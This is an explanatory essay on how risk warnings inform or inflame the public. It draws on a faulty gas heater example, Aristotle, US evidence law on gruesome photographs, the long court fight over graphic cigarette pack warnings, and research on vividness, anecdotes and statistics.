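# Informing and inflaming the public about technology risks

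## What it means to inform and to inflame

Risk communication means telling people about hazards they may face, so that they can protect themselves or decide which risks to accept. Governments put warnings on cigarette packets, engineers report faults in machines, and scientists, companies and campaigners argue in public about nuclear power, new medicines and artificial intelligence (AI). People often judge such warnings by whether they inform the public or inflame it.

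Many warnings are hard to classify as either informing or inflaming. One example is the warning that a lithium button battery lodged in a small child's gullet can cause severe burns within two hours, and that children have died of such burns. A parent who did not know this learns something useful and is probably frightened as well.

To inform people, as used here, is to bring their beliefs closer to what the evidence supports by giving them that evidence. To inflame them is to raise their fear, anger or hostility beyond what the evidence supports, or without regard to it. By these definitions, the sentence about the battery informs. The parent's fear doesn't make it inflammatory, because the danger is real and the fear is about that danger. The same message can both inform and inflame. If a broadcaster repeated the sentence every hour over film of a funeral, until parents feared a television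 remote in a locked drawer, the sentence would still be true and would still inform people who hadn't heard it before, but the broadcasts would also inflame.

### Four tests

Someone who calls a warning informative or inflammatory may be judging any of four things: whether its content is true, whether it leaves the audience better calibrated, whether the feeling it provokes is proportionate to the danger, and what people do next. To see how these differ, suppose that 100,000 homes have the same gas heater. A weak valve will make one heater in 1,000 leak carbon monoxide at some point in its ten-year life. A leak can kill people in their sleep, and a free replacement valve removes the fault.

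Truth is a property of the message, so an engineer can check it without meeting any readers. A true message can still mislead. "Leaks doubled last year" may be accurate when the count went from one to two, but an owner who hears only that may imagine hundreds.

Calibration is the match between how likely people think something is and how likely the evidence makes it, so testing it requires asking the audience for their estimates. Calibration can improve even when people have not been informed. An owner who thinks the chance of a leak is one in a million, then believes a false rumour that it is one in 500, ends up closer to the right figure. The rumour has not informed her, because she did not change her mind based on evidence and the next rumour could move her estimate in any direction. Calibration is hardest to check for an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent,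 drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency and informed people disagree about what the evidence supports.

Two owners can both believe the figure of one in 1,000 and feel quite differently about it. Psychologists use the word affect for the good or bad feeling a person has when thinking of something. An owner who lies awake over a chance of one in 1,000, and would do the same over one in a million, shows probability neglect, because she reacts to how bad the outcome would be and gives little weight to how likely it is. Her beliefs may still be perfectly calibrated. Vivid presentation, which is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally interesting, can feed such a feeling whether or not the content is true. An owner can also react too little, if she knows the figure and knows that a leak can kill but does not care enough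 to order the valve.

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do. Its effect depends partly on efficacy, which is people's belief that a remedy works and that they can carry it out. A frightened owner who has heard of the free valve can fit it, but one who hasn't may switch off the heater and burn charcoal indoors, which also gives off carbon monoxide.

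In debates on technology, people apply these tests alone or together, usually without naming them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk about AI risk, starts with whether people act. The paper argues that the American public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low beside others, and that without large-scale mobilisation, policy will probably favour the industry. By that standard, a warning has failed if nobody acts on it, even if everybody believes it. An older word for mobilising people is "agitation", which also means a disturbed state of mind, but a campaign can mobilise its supporters through petitions and meetings and still leave them calm.

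Yasmin Afina, a researcher on security and technology, wrote *Intelligence is dead* (2022) in response to reports that a Google engineer believed the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. She called over-hyped narratives about AI "not only alarmist" but "also misleading", treating alarmism and falsehood as separate faults. She also feared that such stories would distract people from the technology's ethical and legal risks and make them over-confident in its reliability. If she was right, a story that alarms people about sentience can also leave them too little concerned about the risks they should worry about.

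### One heater, four notices

Truth and tone vary independently, as four possible notices about the heater show.

| | Calm | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | "One heater in 1,000 will leak carbon monoxide over ten years. A free valve removes the fault." | "One heater in 1,000 will leak carbon monoxide over ten years. The gas has no smell and can kill a family in their sleep. Order the free valve today." |
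| **Inaccurate** | "The valve poses no danger. Owners need do nothing." | "One heater in ten will leak. The makers know it, and they are letting your children die to save the price of a valve." |

The alarming notice is the more informative of the two accurate ones. An owner who does not know that the gas is odourless may wait to smell it before acting. In this example the frightening details are also the useful ones, so cutting them to keep owners calm would make the notice less informative.

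The calm, inaccurate notice could well do the most harm, because it removes the reason to fit the valve. Yet it would rarely be accused of inflaming the public, and people who look only for excessive emotion will miss it. The word "inflame" has no everyday opposite that means lulling people who ought to be worried.

Whether a warning is accurate is a separate question from whether the harm occurs. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not come, and a miss is a harm that comes without a warning. Of every 1,000 owners who read an accurate notice and ignore it, about 999 will never have a leak, and some of them will remember the notice as a false alarm. There have been real cases of mistaken alarm and of mistaken reassurance, and people looking back on them also have trouble separating accuracy from outcome.

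### Feeling and judgement

The contrast between informing and inflaming draws on an old view of the mind in which feeling and reason compete, so that more of one leaves less room for the other. On this view, an alarming message always reduces understanding, even when every word of it is true. Aristotle illustrated the view in the *Rhetoric*, where he compared moving a judge to anger, envy or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He was criticizing teachers who trained speakers to work on a court's emotions, because such appeals have nothing to do with the facts of the case. He thought the danger was greater in lawsuits, where jurors decide other people's affairs, than in political assemblies, where citizens decide their own and can guard against irrelevant talk.

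Yet Aristotle soon listed stirring emotion among the three means by which a speech persuades, along with the speaker's character and the proof itself. In Book II of the same work, he described fear as involving a good deal of thought. He defined it as a pain or disturbance that comes from picturing a destructive or painful evil ahead. Fear rests on belief, since people don't fear what they think cannot happen to them. The evil must also seem near, which is why people who know that they will die are mostly untroubled by it. And fear requires some faint hope of escape, because it makes people think about what they can do, and nobody deliberates about a hopeless case. When an audience ought to be frightened, he advised speakers to present evidence of the danger by pointing out that it has happened to people stronger than their listeners, and to people like them.

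The two passages are consistent if the complaint about the bent rule applies only to emotions that are irrelevant to the question. Pity for a defendant's children is irrelevant to whether he committed the crime, but a heater owner's fear of a leak is about the thing she has to judge.

Modern appraisal theories of emotion develop the same idea in a form that psychologists can test. According to these theories, which Craig Smith, Phoebe Ellsworth and others worked out in the 1980s, an emotion arises when a person quickly evaluates whether their situation is bad for them, how certain they are, who is responsible, and whether they can do anything about it. An owner who learns that her heater already has the new valve evaluates her situation differently, and her fear should fade. If emotions involve evaluations, it makes sense to ask whether an emotion's evaluation of its object is correct. Philosophers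 call an emotion fitting when it is, so fear is fitting when its object is dangerous.

The older picture still has some value, because an evaluation can be hasty or wrong, and a feeling can outlast the belief that caused it. But under the rival view, a critic of a warning has to show that the fear it caused was mistaken, excessive or beside the point, not just that people were frightened.

### Fear, anxiety, anger and panic

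Fear is a response to a definite danger that seems close, such as a faulty valve that an owner finds in her own heater. Anxiety is vaguer and tends to last longer, and the anxious person may be unable to name what she expects. The owner may be anxious if she has read only that "some appliances" leak. Anger requires a wrong and somebody to blame for it, so she will be angry if she learns that the maker hid the fault. Panic is fear so strong that it prevents deliberation, which Aristotle thought fear encourages. A man has panicked if he jumps from an upstairs window because his gas alarm is beeping for a new battery.

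"Inflame" usually suggests anger: people speak of inflaming tempers or crowds, but seldom of inflaming a phobia. Most research on warnings, however, is about fear, and its results may not apply to anger. Aristotle thought that anger makes people confident, and that confidence is the opposite of fear. Experimental psychology supports at least the first point. Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, reviewed findings that angry or disgusted people feel more certain of their opinions, and that this certainty can weaken their motive to examine information closely. Angry people also judge the same act to be more intentional than other people do, even when something unrelated made them angry. So an experiment showing that frightened readers learn as much as calm ones would answer one objection to the alarming but accurate notice about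 the heater, but it would be little evidence about the notice that accuses the makers of letting children die.

### Gruesome photographs and Rule 403

American courts have had to handle exhibits that both inform and inflame. The US Code's *Rule 403* (2013) allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if its probative value (its value as proof) is substantially outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice or certain other harms, such as misleading the jury. The committee that drafted the rule explained that evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it pushes jurors to decide for the wrong kind of reason, "commonly, though not necessarily, an emotional one". The standard example is a gruesome photograph in a murder trial, which shows the jury where the wounds are and how severe they are, but may also make them want to punish somebody. The judge has to weigh both effects, and because the danger must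 substantially outweigh the probative value, the rule favors letting the jury see the photograph.

Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial just because it harms the other side's case. The treatise chapter *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out that courts would otherwise have to exclude the most probative evidence, such as a confession. Warnings need the same distinction. A fall in sales of the heater would not be evidence that the notice had inflamed anybody.

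Koehlert-Page (2015), in *Tell Us a Story but Don't Make it a Good One*, argued that judges' opinions often treat "unfair prejudice" as meaning "emotionally evocative", as if emotion itself threatened reason, when research suggests that people need emotion to make decisions at all. She described showing her law students scenes from the film *Mystic River*, in which a kidnapped boy grows up to become a murder suspect. The students feel for him and do not want him to be guilty, but most can still see how he might be. Their reaction is weak evidence about juries, because nobody's liberty is at stake in a classroom. Her argument also has a gap, since emotion may be necessary for making decisions and still make a decision worse in a particular case or at a particular strength.

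The U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) gives the fullest guidance on the method of weighing. Prosecutors had charged Old Chief with possessing a gun as a convicted felon. He offered to admit to a conviction of the relevant kind so that the jury would not hear that it was for an assault causing serious injury. The prosecution insisted on presenting the record, and the trial judge allowed it. The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so. A judge should assess the "twin tendencies" of an exhibit, then compare it with the other proof available. If a substitute proves as much with less risk of unfair prejudice, the original's value goes down. The Court reasoned that without this comparison, lawyers could always choose the most prejudicial version of a relevant fact.

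For the heater, this method means asking whether a calmer notice would teach as much. The calm notice in the table does not, because it omits the lack of smell. A notice that added this fact in the same flat tone might, and the frightening version would then need a justification other than its content. One possible justification is that a bare admission can prove a fact without conveying its human importance. In a case about such an admission, the U.S. Supreme Court limited its holding to proof of a defendant's status as a felon and said that prosecutors may generally tell a full story, because jurors often need the "persuasive power of the concrete and particular" to face a hard duty.

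Experiments with mock jurors show how difficult it is to measure separately how much evidence informs and how much it inflames. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, varied both the photographs and the verbal evidence in a trial. Gruesome words changed neither emotions nor verdicts, while gruesome photographs made jurors angrier at the defendant. The conviction rate was 41.2 percent with gruesome photographs, 38.2 percent with neutral ones and 8.8 percent with none, so nearly all of the increase came with having a photograph of any kind. We cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the neutral photographs taught the jurors something or whether any photograph lends a case more weight than it deserves.

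One way around the problem is to hold the information constant. A Louisiana court did something like this in 1963, when it accepted two black-and-white photographs and rejected fifteen in colour as irrelevant except to inflame the jury. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarises an experiment by Jessica Salerno in which mock jurors saw the same gruesome pictures in either colour or black and white. Only the colour versions raised disgust enough to increase convictions. In an earlier mock trial, however, both versions roughly doubled the proportion of guilty verdicts, so removing the colour from a picture does not reliably remove its effect on jurors.

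Salerno and Phalen tested a case closer to technology risk. Their mock jurors read about a man who lost his leg when his car hit a guardrail and who sued the guardrail's manufacturer. All read a description of the injury, and some also saw a picture of the severed leg. Those who saw the picture felt more disgust. Jurors who felt more disgust agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence on matters unrelated to the injury, agreed less with the defence's, and were more likely to find the manufacturer liable. Damage awards did not change. This pattern is odd if the picture worked by informing, since it shows how bad the injury was, which bears on damages far more than on whether the guardrail was at fault. The link from disgust to verdict is statistical, because the experimenters assigned the picture but only measured the disgust. Still, this is the clearest case here of a true image shifting opinion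 on a question it does not help settle.

The parallel with public warnings has limits. A judge can look at the photograph before the jury does and tell jurors how to use it, but nobody does this for newspaper readers. Jurors also decide what has already happened, and their anger at a defendant doesn't help them work that out, whereas owners of a faulty heater have to decide what to do, and fear of the leak may help them act. American courts have treated a closer case, frightening pictures on cigarette packets, as a question of free speech.

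## Whether a frightening image can state a fact: cigarette warnings in court and in trials

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. A government that orders a warning onto cigarette packets forces the maker to speak on its own packaging, so American judges had to decide when a government may make a seller warn customers about its product, and whether a frightening picture changes the answer.

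The dispute began in 2009, when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Congress wrote nine short text warnings, among them "Cigarettes cause cancer" and "Smoking can kill you", and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add colour pictures of the harm smoking does. The words and picture together would fill the top half of the front and back of every packet and a fifth of every advertisement. The warnings then in use dated from 1984 and took up about a twentieth of the packet, usually on the side. The tobacco companies objected mainly to the pictures and the space they would take up, and did not deny that smoking causes the harms described in the nine warnings.

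### What a government can make a seller say

The governing rule comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose newspaper advertisements did not say that clients who lost might still owe court costs. The state required lawyers who advertised contingent fees, which clients pay only if they win, to say whether they calculated their percentage before or after deducting those costs. The Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because its information benefits consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact.

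Under the Zauderer standard, a government may require a commercial disclosure if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is reasonably related to an aim such as preventing deception and does not unduly burden the advertiser. When a disclosure falls outside this standard, judges usually apply a stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on advertisements promoting electricity use. The government must then prove that its aim is substantial and that the measure directly advances it and goes no further than necessary.

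The difference matters because agencies seldom have proof of a new warning's effects before it is printed. If a picture of a diseased lung is purely factual, the government needs to show only that the warning is reasonably connected to its aim. When the Court ruled on the Ohio lawyer's advertisement, which included a drawing of a contraceptive device, it had already accepted that illustrations may "impart information directly". It did not have to decide whether a picture that frightens people can state a fact.

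### The images of 2011

The FDA published its first nine images in 2011. They included a man smoking through a surgical hole in his throat, a corpse with staples in its chest, a crying woman, a baby in a cloud of smoke, and a man whose T-shirt read "I QUIT". Every image came with the number 1-800-QUIT-NOW.

To choose them from 36 candidates, the FDA commissioned an online study of 18,000 people. Some participants saw only the new text, in the small side-panel format of the old warnings, and others saw the text with a picture. The researchers asked about intentions to quit or not to start, knowledge of the risks, and what the FDA called salience, which it defined partly as feeling "depressed", "discouraged" or "afraid". The agency gave most attention to salience. Earlier research suggested that smokers who react strongly to a warning are more likely to have read it and thought about it, so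 the FDA treated the feeling as a sign that people had taken in the message. But a picture could score well on that measure without teaching people anything. And because the text-only group saw the small format, the study could not separate the effect of adding a picture from that of making the warning bigger.

Five tobacco companies sued, and a district judge in Washington ruled for them in February 2012. *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*, an entry in Tobacco Control Laws' online collection of tobacco cases, includes extracts from his decision. He read the pictures literally. He took the image of a corpse to suggest that smoking leads to autopsies, and the government had offered no evidence that autopsies are a common consequence of smoking. He concluded that the FDA had "crafted" the images "to evoke a strong emotional response" that would make people quit or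 never start.

The government appealed, and in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), two of the three judges on the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) agreed with the companies. They read Zauderer as covering only disclosures that prevent deception, and thought the FDA had not shown that cigarette packets would deceive anyone. They also denied that the images were purely factual, saying that some, such as the crying woman and the man in the T-shirt, gave no information about health, and that others could mislead. For example, a viewer might take the man with the hole in his throat to mean that smokers commonly need this operation, when the FDA meant him to represent addiction. The judges called the images "inflammatory" and "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion", designed to "browbeat consumers into quitting".

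Only the last of these complaints is about emotion. A cheerful picture can also be empty or misleading, and the picture of the man in the T-shirt was not very frightening. For the complaint about emotion, the majority relied on the FDA's own brief, which cited research that worry and disgust predict how well consumers understand a warning. The judges treated this almost as an admission that the images were not meant to inform. But if the research is right, a designer who wants people to understand a warning has a reason to want them worried, so intending to provoke emotion doesn't rule out intending to inform.

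After rejecting Zauderer, the majority applied the stricter test and asked for proof that the images would reduce smoking, but the FDA had little. Canada introduced pictorial warnings in 2001, and the share of Canadians aged 15 or older who smoked fell from 24 percent in 2000 to 22 percent in 2001 and 21 percent in 2002. But Canada had also raised cigarette taxes and restricted smoking in public. The FDA's own analysis predicted that its warnings would cut the US smoking rate by 0.088 percent, a figure it conceded was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The government argued that it also had an interest in "effectively communicating" the risks, but the judges found that the only measure of effectiveness in the FDA's rule was how many people quit or never start smoking.

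### Judge Rogers's dissent and the Sixth Circuit

Judge Rogers, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the majority had looked at the pictures without reading the words beside them. The man with the hole in his throat appeared with the sentence "Cigarettes are addictive". Together, the picture and sentence conveyed that some people cannot stop smoking even after surgery for cancer, and the government's lawyer said that half of patients with head and neck cancer go on smoking. The corpse appeared with "Smoking can kill you". Rogers wrote that autopsies may be uncommon among smokers, but so are the coffins and gravestones that might have illustrated the same sentence. Viewers would understand a gravestone as a symbol of death.

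She thought a disclosure could be accurate, emotive and persuasive at once, and that anyone who understood what smoking does would probably be upset. She also pointed out that, oddly, the companies' argument would let a government disclose less about a product the worse its effects were. She objected only to the telephone number, because it was an instruction to quit rather than a fact about health, and because the FDA had not considered less intrusive ways to advertise the service.

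Her defence works less well for images that add a mood to a fact stated in the text. She took the picture of the man in the T-shirt to mean that he had quit and was alive and healthy, but a viewer has to get most of that from the text. The picture of the crying woman accompanied a warning that tobacco smoke causes fatal lung disease in non-smokers. Such disease does leave people bereaved, but a photograph of a woman crying cannot show why she is crying.

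Five months earlier, the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court covering Kentucky and neighbouring states, had considered the same Act in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA* (2012). The companies had brought that suit before the FDA chose any images, so they had to show that the requirement was unconstitutional whatever pictures the agency picked. Two of the three judges thought this amounted to claiming that no picture can be accurate. They listed pictures that would qualify as factual, including a smoker's lungs beside a non-smoker's and a doctor examining an X-ray of a cancerous lung. They also rejected the idea that a disclosure falls outside Zauderer if it provokes a strong reaction, reasoning that facts can upset people and "even overwhelm reason" and still be facts.

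The two decisions are compatible, since some frightening pictures could state facts even if the FDA's first nine did not. But the Sixth Circuit asked whether a disclosure conveys a fact or an opinion, regardless of how people feel when they see it, while the D.C. majority thought that a picture's intended emotional effect counted against treating it as factual.

### New images, tested differently

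According to Tobacco Control Laws, the Justice Department did not ask the Supreme Court to review its defeat, and the FDA redesigned the warnings. The agency issued a new rule in 2020, only after health groups had sued over the delay. The rule had eleven warnings, and the agency had changed their pictures, wording and stated purpose.

A certified medical illustrator designed the pictures to show each condition as it typically appears, without "non-essential elements". Pictures that viewers could take literally, such as a woman with a tumour swelling her neck, replaced the FDA's symbols and weeping relatives. Much of the new text concerned diseases that people may not connect with cigarettes, because a 2014 Surgeon General's report had newly attributed eleven diseases to smoking. One warning stated that smoking causes bladder cancer, which can lead to bloody urine. Others named type 2 diabetes,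 cataracts and the loss of a limb.

In 2020 the FDA also changed its stated aim from reducing smoking to "greater public understanding" of the consequences. It tested how well the new warnings raised awareness and used the results to refine them. In 2011 it had instead tested whether the warnings made people afraid.

R.J. Reynolds and other companies sued in Texas, where a district judge ruled in 2022 that photorealistic pictures are too open to interpretation to count as purely factual. A picture illustrating heart disease, for instance, might suggest to some viewers that open-heart surgery is the usual treatment. The Fifth Circuit appeals court unanimously reversed the ruling in March 2024. Judge Smith (2024), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, wrote that the warnings are "both factual and uncontroversial", whatever their emotional impact.

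Smith held that a viewer's emotional response has no bearing on whether a statement is true. He noted that bankruptcy is distressing, yet the Supreme Court had upheld a rule requiring certain advertisers to mention it, and the Court did not discuss how readers would feel. He compared the FDA's images to those in a medical textbook. He reasoned that a viewer would interpret each picture through the sentence beside it, so the judge in Texas had been wrong to consider the pictures alone. Smith also accepted that informing the public is a sufficient aim even when nobody has been deceived. The full D.C. Circuit had adopted that position in 2014, when it overruled the 2012 decision.

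Smith used "factual" narrowly, to mean that a statement can be shown to be false, unlike an opinion. He considered accuracy separately, under "uncontroversial", and found that the companies had not seriously disputed the science. He added that a consequence with scientific support is factual "even if exaggerated or non-modal", meaning that it need not be the most common one. A warning can therefore pass this test and still leave people with a poor sense of how likely each harm is. Under Smith's ruling, a picture of an amputated foot can state a fact about what smoking does, but it doesn't show how many smokers lose a foot. A smoker who sees it every day may come to think that amputation is likelier than lung disease.

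He found the companies inconsistent for complaining that the warnings were too emotional while also saying they would not work. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet replied in *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings in barest nod to consistency* that the two claims are consistent, since people notice many things without learning from them or changing what they do. She leaned towards requiring governments to show a real likelihood that a disclosure will change the decisions of a noticeable share of consumers. Otherwise, she argued, officials can tell themselves they are protecting consumers while blaming those who go on making "bad" decisions.

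### Why American packets still have no pictures

The Supreme Court declined to review Smith's decision on 25 November 2024, according to Tobacco Control Laws. The case then returned to Texas, where the companies still had objections unrelated to free speech. The district judge postponed the rule, and on 18 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement because Congress had prescribed nine warnings and the FDA had required eleven. Congress had let the agency "adjust" the text of the warnings, but the judges thought this did not allow it to add new ones. They said that a restaurant customer who may choose one of nine listed sides cannot order a tenth, in a comparison quoted by the legal news site Regulatory Oversight.

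The August decision is provisional because the Texas court has not yet given final judgment. It also leaves the 2024 ruling on speech in force, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *FDA’s Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold*. In a parallel case, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. FDA*, a federal court in Georgia struck down the whole rule because the FDA had not disclosed important data when it invited public comment. The government's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. For now, American smokers still see the text warnings from 1984.

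When judges decide whether to delay a rule, they weigh the potential harm to each side. In the August 2026 ruling, the companies faced the cost of redesigning their packaging, while the FDA could show no comparable hardship. FBT Gibbons reports that this was especially because the warnings were meant to inform people rather than change their behaviour. The FDA had lost in 2012 because it lacked proof that its pictures would stop people smoking, but dropping that claim made the warnings seem less urgent to the judges this time.

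### What the pictures did to smokers

During the litigation, researchers put pictorial warnings on real cigarette packets and followed the smokers who used them. These trials bear on the two assumptions that the judges disagreed about in 2012: that emotion helps people take in a warning, and that a warning changes what they do.

Evans, Peters and colleagues tested the first in *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (2015). They recruited 293 adults in Philadelphia and Columbus, Ohio, who smoked between 5 and 40 cigarettes a day and did not intend to quit. For four weeks each person received their usual brand in packets with a text-only warning, a picture with text, or a picture with more detailed text. The analysis covered the 244 who finished.

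Smokers with pictures on their packets came to feel worse about smoking. Those who felt worse examined the warnings more closely and found them more credible, and these reactions were associated with higher estimates of the risk and stronger intentions to quit. Pictures also helped people remember what the warnings said and, indirectly, improved their knowledge of smoking's risks, both at the end of the trial and a month later. This is roughly the process the FDA had described to the D.C. Circuit. The detailed text, by contrast, made the warnings less credible.

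The researchers assigned the pictures but only measured the feelings, as in the jury experiment with the severed leg, so smokers who were already uneasy could have both recoiled from the pictures and read the text more carefully. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that strong feeling must displace thought.

A much larger trial by Brewer, Hall, Noar and colleagues, *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), tested whether pictures change behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to have either a Surgeon General's text warning on the side of their packets for four weeks or one of the 2009 Act's warnings, with a photograph, on the top half of the front and back.

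| Outcome | Text on the side | Picture and text on front and back |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit during the four weeks | 34% | 40% |
| Had not smoked for at least the last seven days of the trial | 3.8% | 5.7% |

The difference in quit attempts was about one extra attempt for every 17 smokers who received the pictures. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit called it "mere speculation" that people who think more about quitting will act on it, and this trial provides the kind of evidence the judges said was missing. But four weeks is too short to show lasting change, and most people who try to quit start smoking again. The pictorial warnings were also bigger, better placed and differently worded, so the result can't be attributed to the photographs alone.

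Brewer and colleagues later examined the reasons in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (2019). Smokers with pictorial warnings paid more attention to them, had stronger negative feelings, thought more about the harms and talked more with other people about the warnings. These reactions helped to explain the extra quit attempts. Smokers' beliefs about how likely smoking was to harm them hardly changed, so the warnings do not seem to have worked by changing those beliefs.

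If informing people means bringing their beliefs closer to the evidence, a warning that doesn't change beliefs has not informed anyone. One possible reason for the lack of change is that most smokers already know smoking is dangerous. A general question about risk also may not detect what they learn about a particular disease, and Evans, Peters and colleagues did find gains in specific knowledge. The FDA's eleven warnings of 2020, which cover less familiar conditions such as cataracts and bladder cancer, might teach more than the photographs in the 2016 trial, which mostly showed familiar dangers. But familiarity is only part of the explanation. Studies that Judge Rogers cited found that many smokers underestimate their own risk even when they accept the general one, so their beliefs could still have become more accurate.

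The pictures did not necessarily inflame smokers, either. A smoker can know that cigarettes kill and not think about it while lighting one, just as a heater owner can know the odds of a leak and never order the valve. A picture on the packet reminds him of the danger when he is about to smoke. If it makes him more afraid, his fear may still be no greater than the evidence supports. According to a presidential panel that Rogers quoted, half of the smokers who became addicted by the age of eighteen will die early from a disease caused by tobacco. The reminder gives the facts a smoker already knows more weight in what he does next, perhaps without changing his estimate of the risk.

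The pictures may instead have worked by making the packet unpleasant to handle, so that smokers reached for it less often. This explanation is less flattering and closer to the D.C. majority's suspicion of browbeating. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some smokers an equally repellent picture unrelated to smoking, such as a blocked drain. If the drain prompted as many attempts to quit as the diseased lung, the effect would not depend on what the picture showed about smoking. Neither trial included such a group.

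## How vividness and fear change people's estimates of risk

In the largest of the cigarette trials, pictures made smokers feel worse and try to quit more often, but hardly changed how likely they thought smoking was to harm them. Those smokers had probably heard the warning many times. People who know less about a hazard have more room to change their minds. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how striking examples and frightening thoughts affect such people's judgement.

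A person's estimate of a risk is the probability she would give if asked. This is separate from how much that probability affects what she decides to do or how much she decides to pay, and a message can change one without changing the other.

### Vivid messages and persuasion

The social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in their book *Human Inference* (1980) that people give vivid information more weight than it deserves as evidence. Their best-known example is a car buyer who has settled on a Volvo after reading a survey of several hundred owners. At a party, a guest tells him about a brother-in-law whose Volvo kept breaking down until he sold it for junk. The story adds only one car to a sample of several hundred, but few buyers could give it so little weight.

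Their claim is about evidence that people give more weight than they would if it were presented less vividly. It doesn't cover details that are useful as well as striking, such as the fact that carbon monoxide has no smell.

Two years later, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments and found little support for the claim. They called the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). In one later experiment, people who heard a concretely worded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. The researchers thought the striking details had distracted listeners from the argument. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, found that vividness could increase persuasion, reduce it or make no difference. They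 argued that the result depends on how favourable the information in people's minds is.

Another team found that people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, even though it did not change their attitudes any more. Critics who expect a lurid warning to sway other readers may likewise be overestimating the effect of vividness.

Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. On average, vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. With a shift of 0.31, a person picked at random from the vivid group would have a more favourable attitude than one picked from the dull group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if vividness had no effect. When the researchers removed the most extreme results, the effect on attitudes fell to 0.17, or about 55 times in 100.

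Even these figures may be too high. The analysis left out experiments that reported a null result without giving the averages behind it, and it lost 30 of the 57 eligible articles because the full text or the necessary data were unavailable. Blondé and Girandola thought publication bias unlikely, but their tests for it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The result also applies less well to warnings, because vividness changed attitudes less when the topic was unpleasant, such as a disease, than when it was pleasant, such as a product for sale. The analysis covered only attitudes and intentions, so it cannot show whether vivid messages made people's estimates of a risk more or less accurate. Replacing neutral information with a personal testimonial changed intentions more than replacing abstract words or pictures with concrete ones.

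### One case against a base rate

A testimonial usually describes one person, while a base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a group. Suppose the owner of a gas heater has read that one heater in 1,000 will leak carbon monoxide over ten years, and that evening she watches a film about a family killed by a leak. She may then judge her risk by the family's story instead of the one-in-1,000 figure.

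With 100,000 heaters in use, the published rate of one in 1,000 implies about 100 leaks, so a television producer looking for an affected family would find one. The producer would also find one if the rate were one in 10,000, because there would still be about ten leaks. The film therefore gives the owner almost no reason to prefer one rate to the other, and her estimate should stay at one in 1,000.

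It may change anyway if she judges by the cases she can call to mind. Say she can picture five homes with this heater: her own, three neighbours' and the one in the film. One of the five leaked, which suggests a rate of 20 percent. She can go badly wrong without abandoning the published figure. If she gives the 20 percent a tenth of the weight and the published 0.1 percent the rest, her new estimate is

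0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%,

or about one in 48. That is roughly 21 times too high.

In psychology, the availability heuristic means judging how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it in *Probability Neglect* (2002) to explain who buys insurance. He noted that the share of people with earthquake cover rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade.

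A single case can be useful evidence. An owner who had never heard of a heater leaking would learn from the film that it can happen and that a leak can kill, but she would learn nothing useful about how often it happens.

Researchers disagreed about whether stories usually persuade people more than statistics until *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers that compared them. It found that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, because the threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally, and that statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low. A warning about a faulty heater meets all three conditions that favour an anecdote. A grave danger to people in another country is severe but does not affect the audience personally, so it is harder to predict whether an anecdote or statistics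 would work better in a warning about it.

Anxiety may give anecdotes even more influence. *How anxiety leads to suboptimal decisions under risky choice situations* (Yang, Saini and Freling, 2015) studied anxious people's tendency to rely on an anecdote even when they had more reliable statistics. *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023) found that stories also come to mind more easily than statistics, which can bias beliefs even among people who paid attention to the figures. In the journal version, published the following year, the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73 percent within a day, and that of a story by 32 percent. The owner in the example may therefore give the published figure its proper weight on the evening she reads it, but be influenced mostly by the film by the end of the week.

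A persuasive story can still be accurate. If a former smoker's account is consistent with the cancer statistics, it may give people a more accurate sense of the risk than figures they soon forget.

### Feelings about a technology

The riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. In reality, technologies with large benefits often carry large risks, as powerful medicines do. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson proposed that people judge both risk and benefit from their general feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

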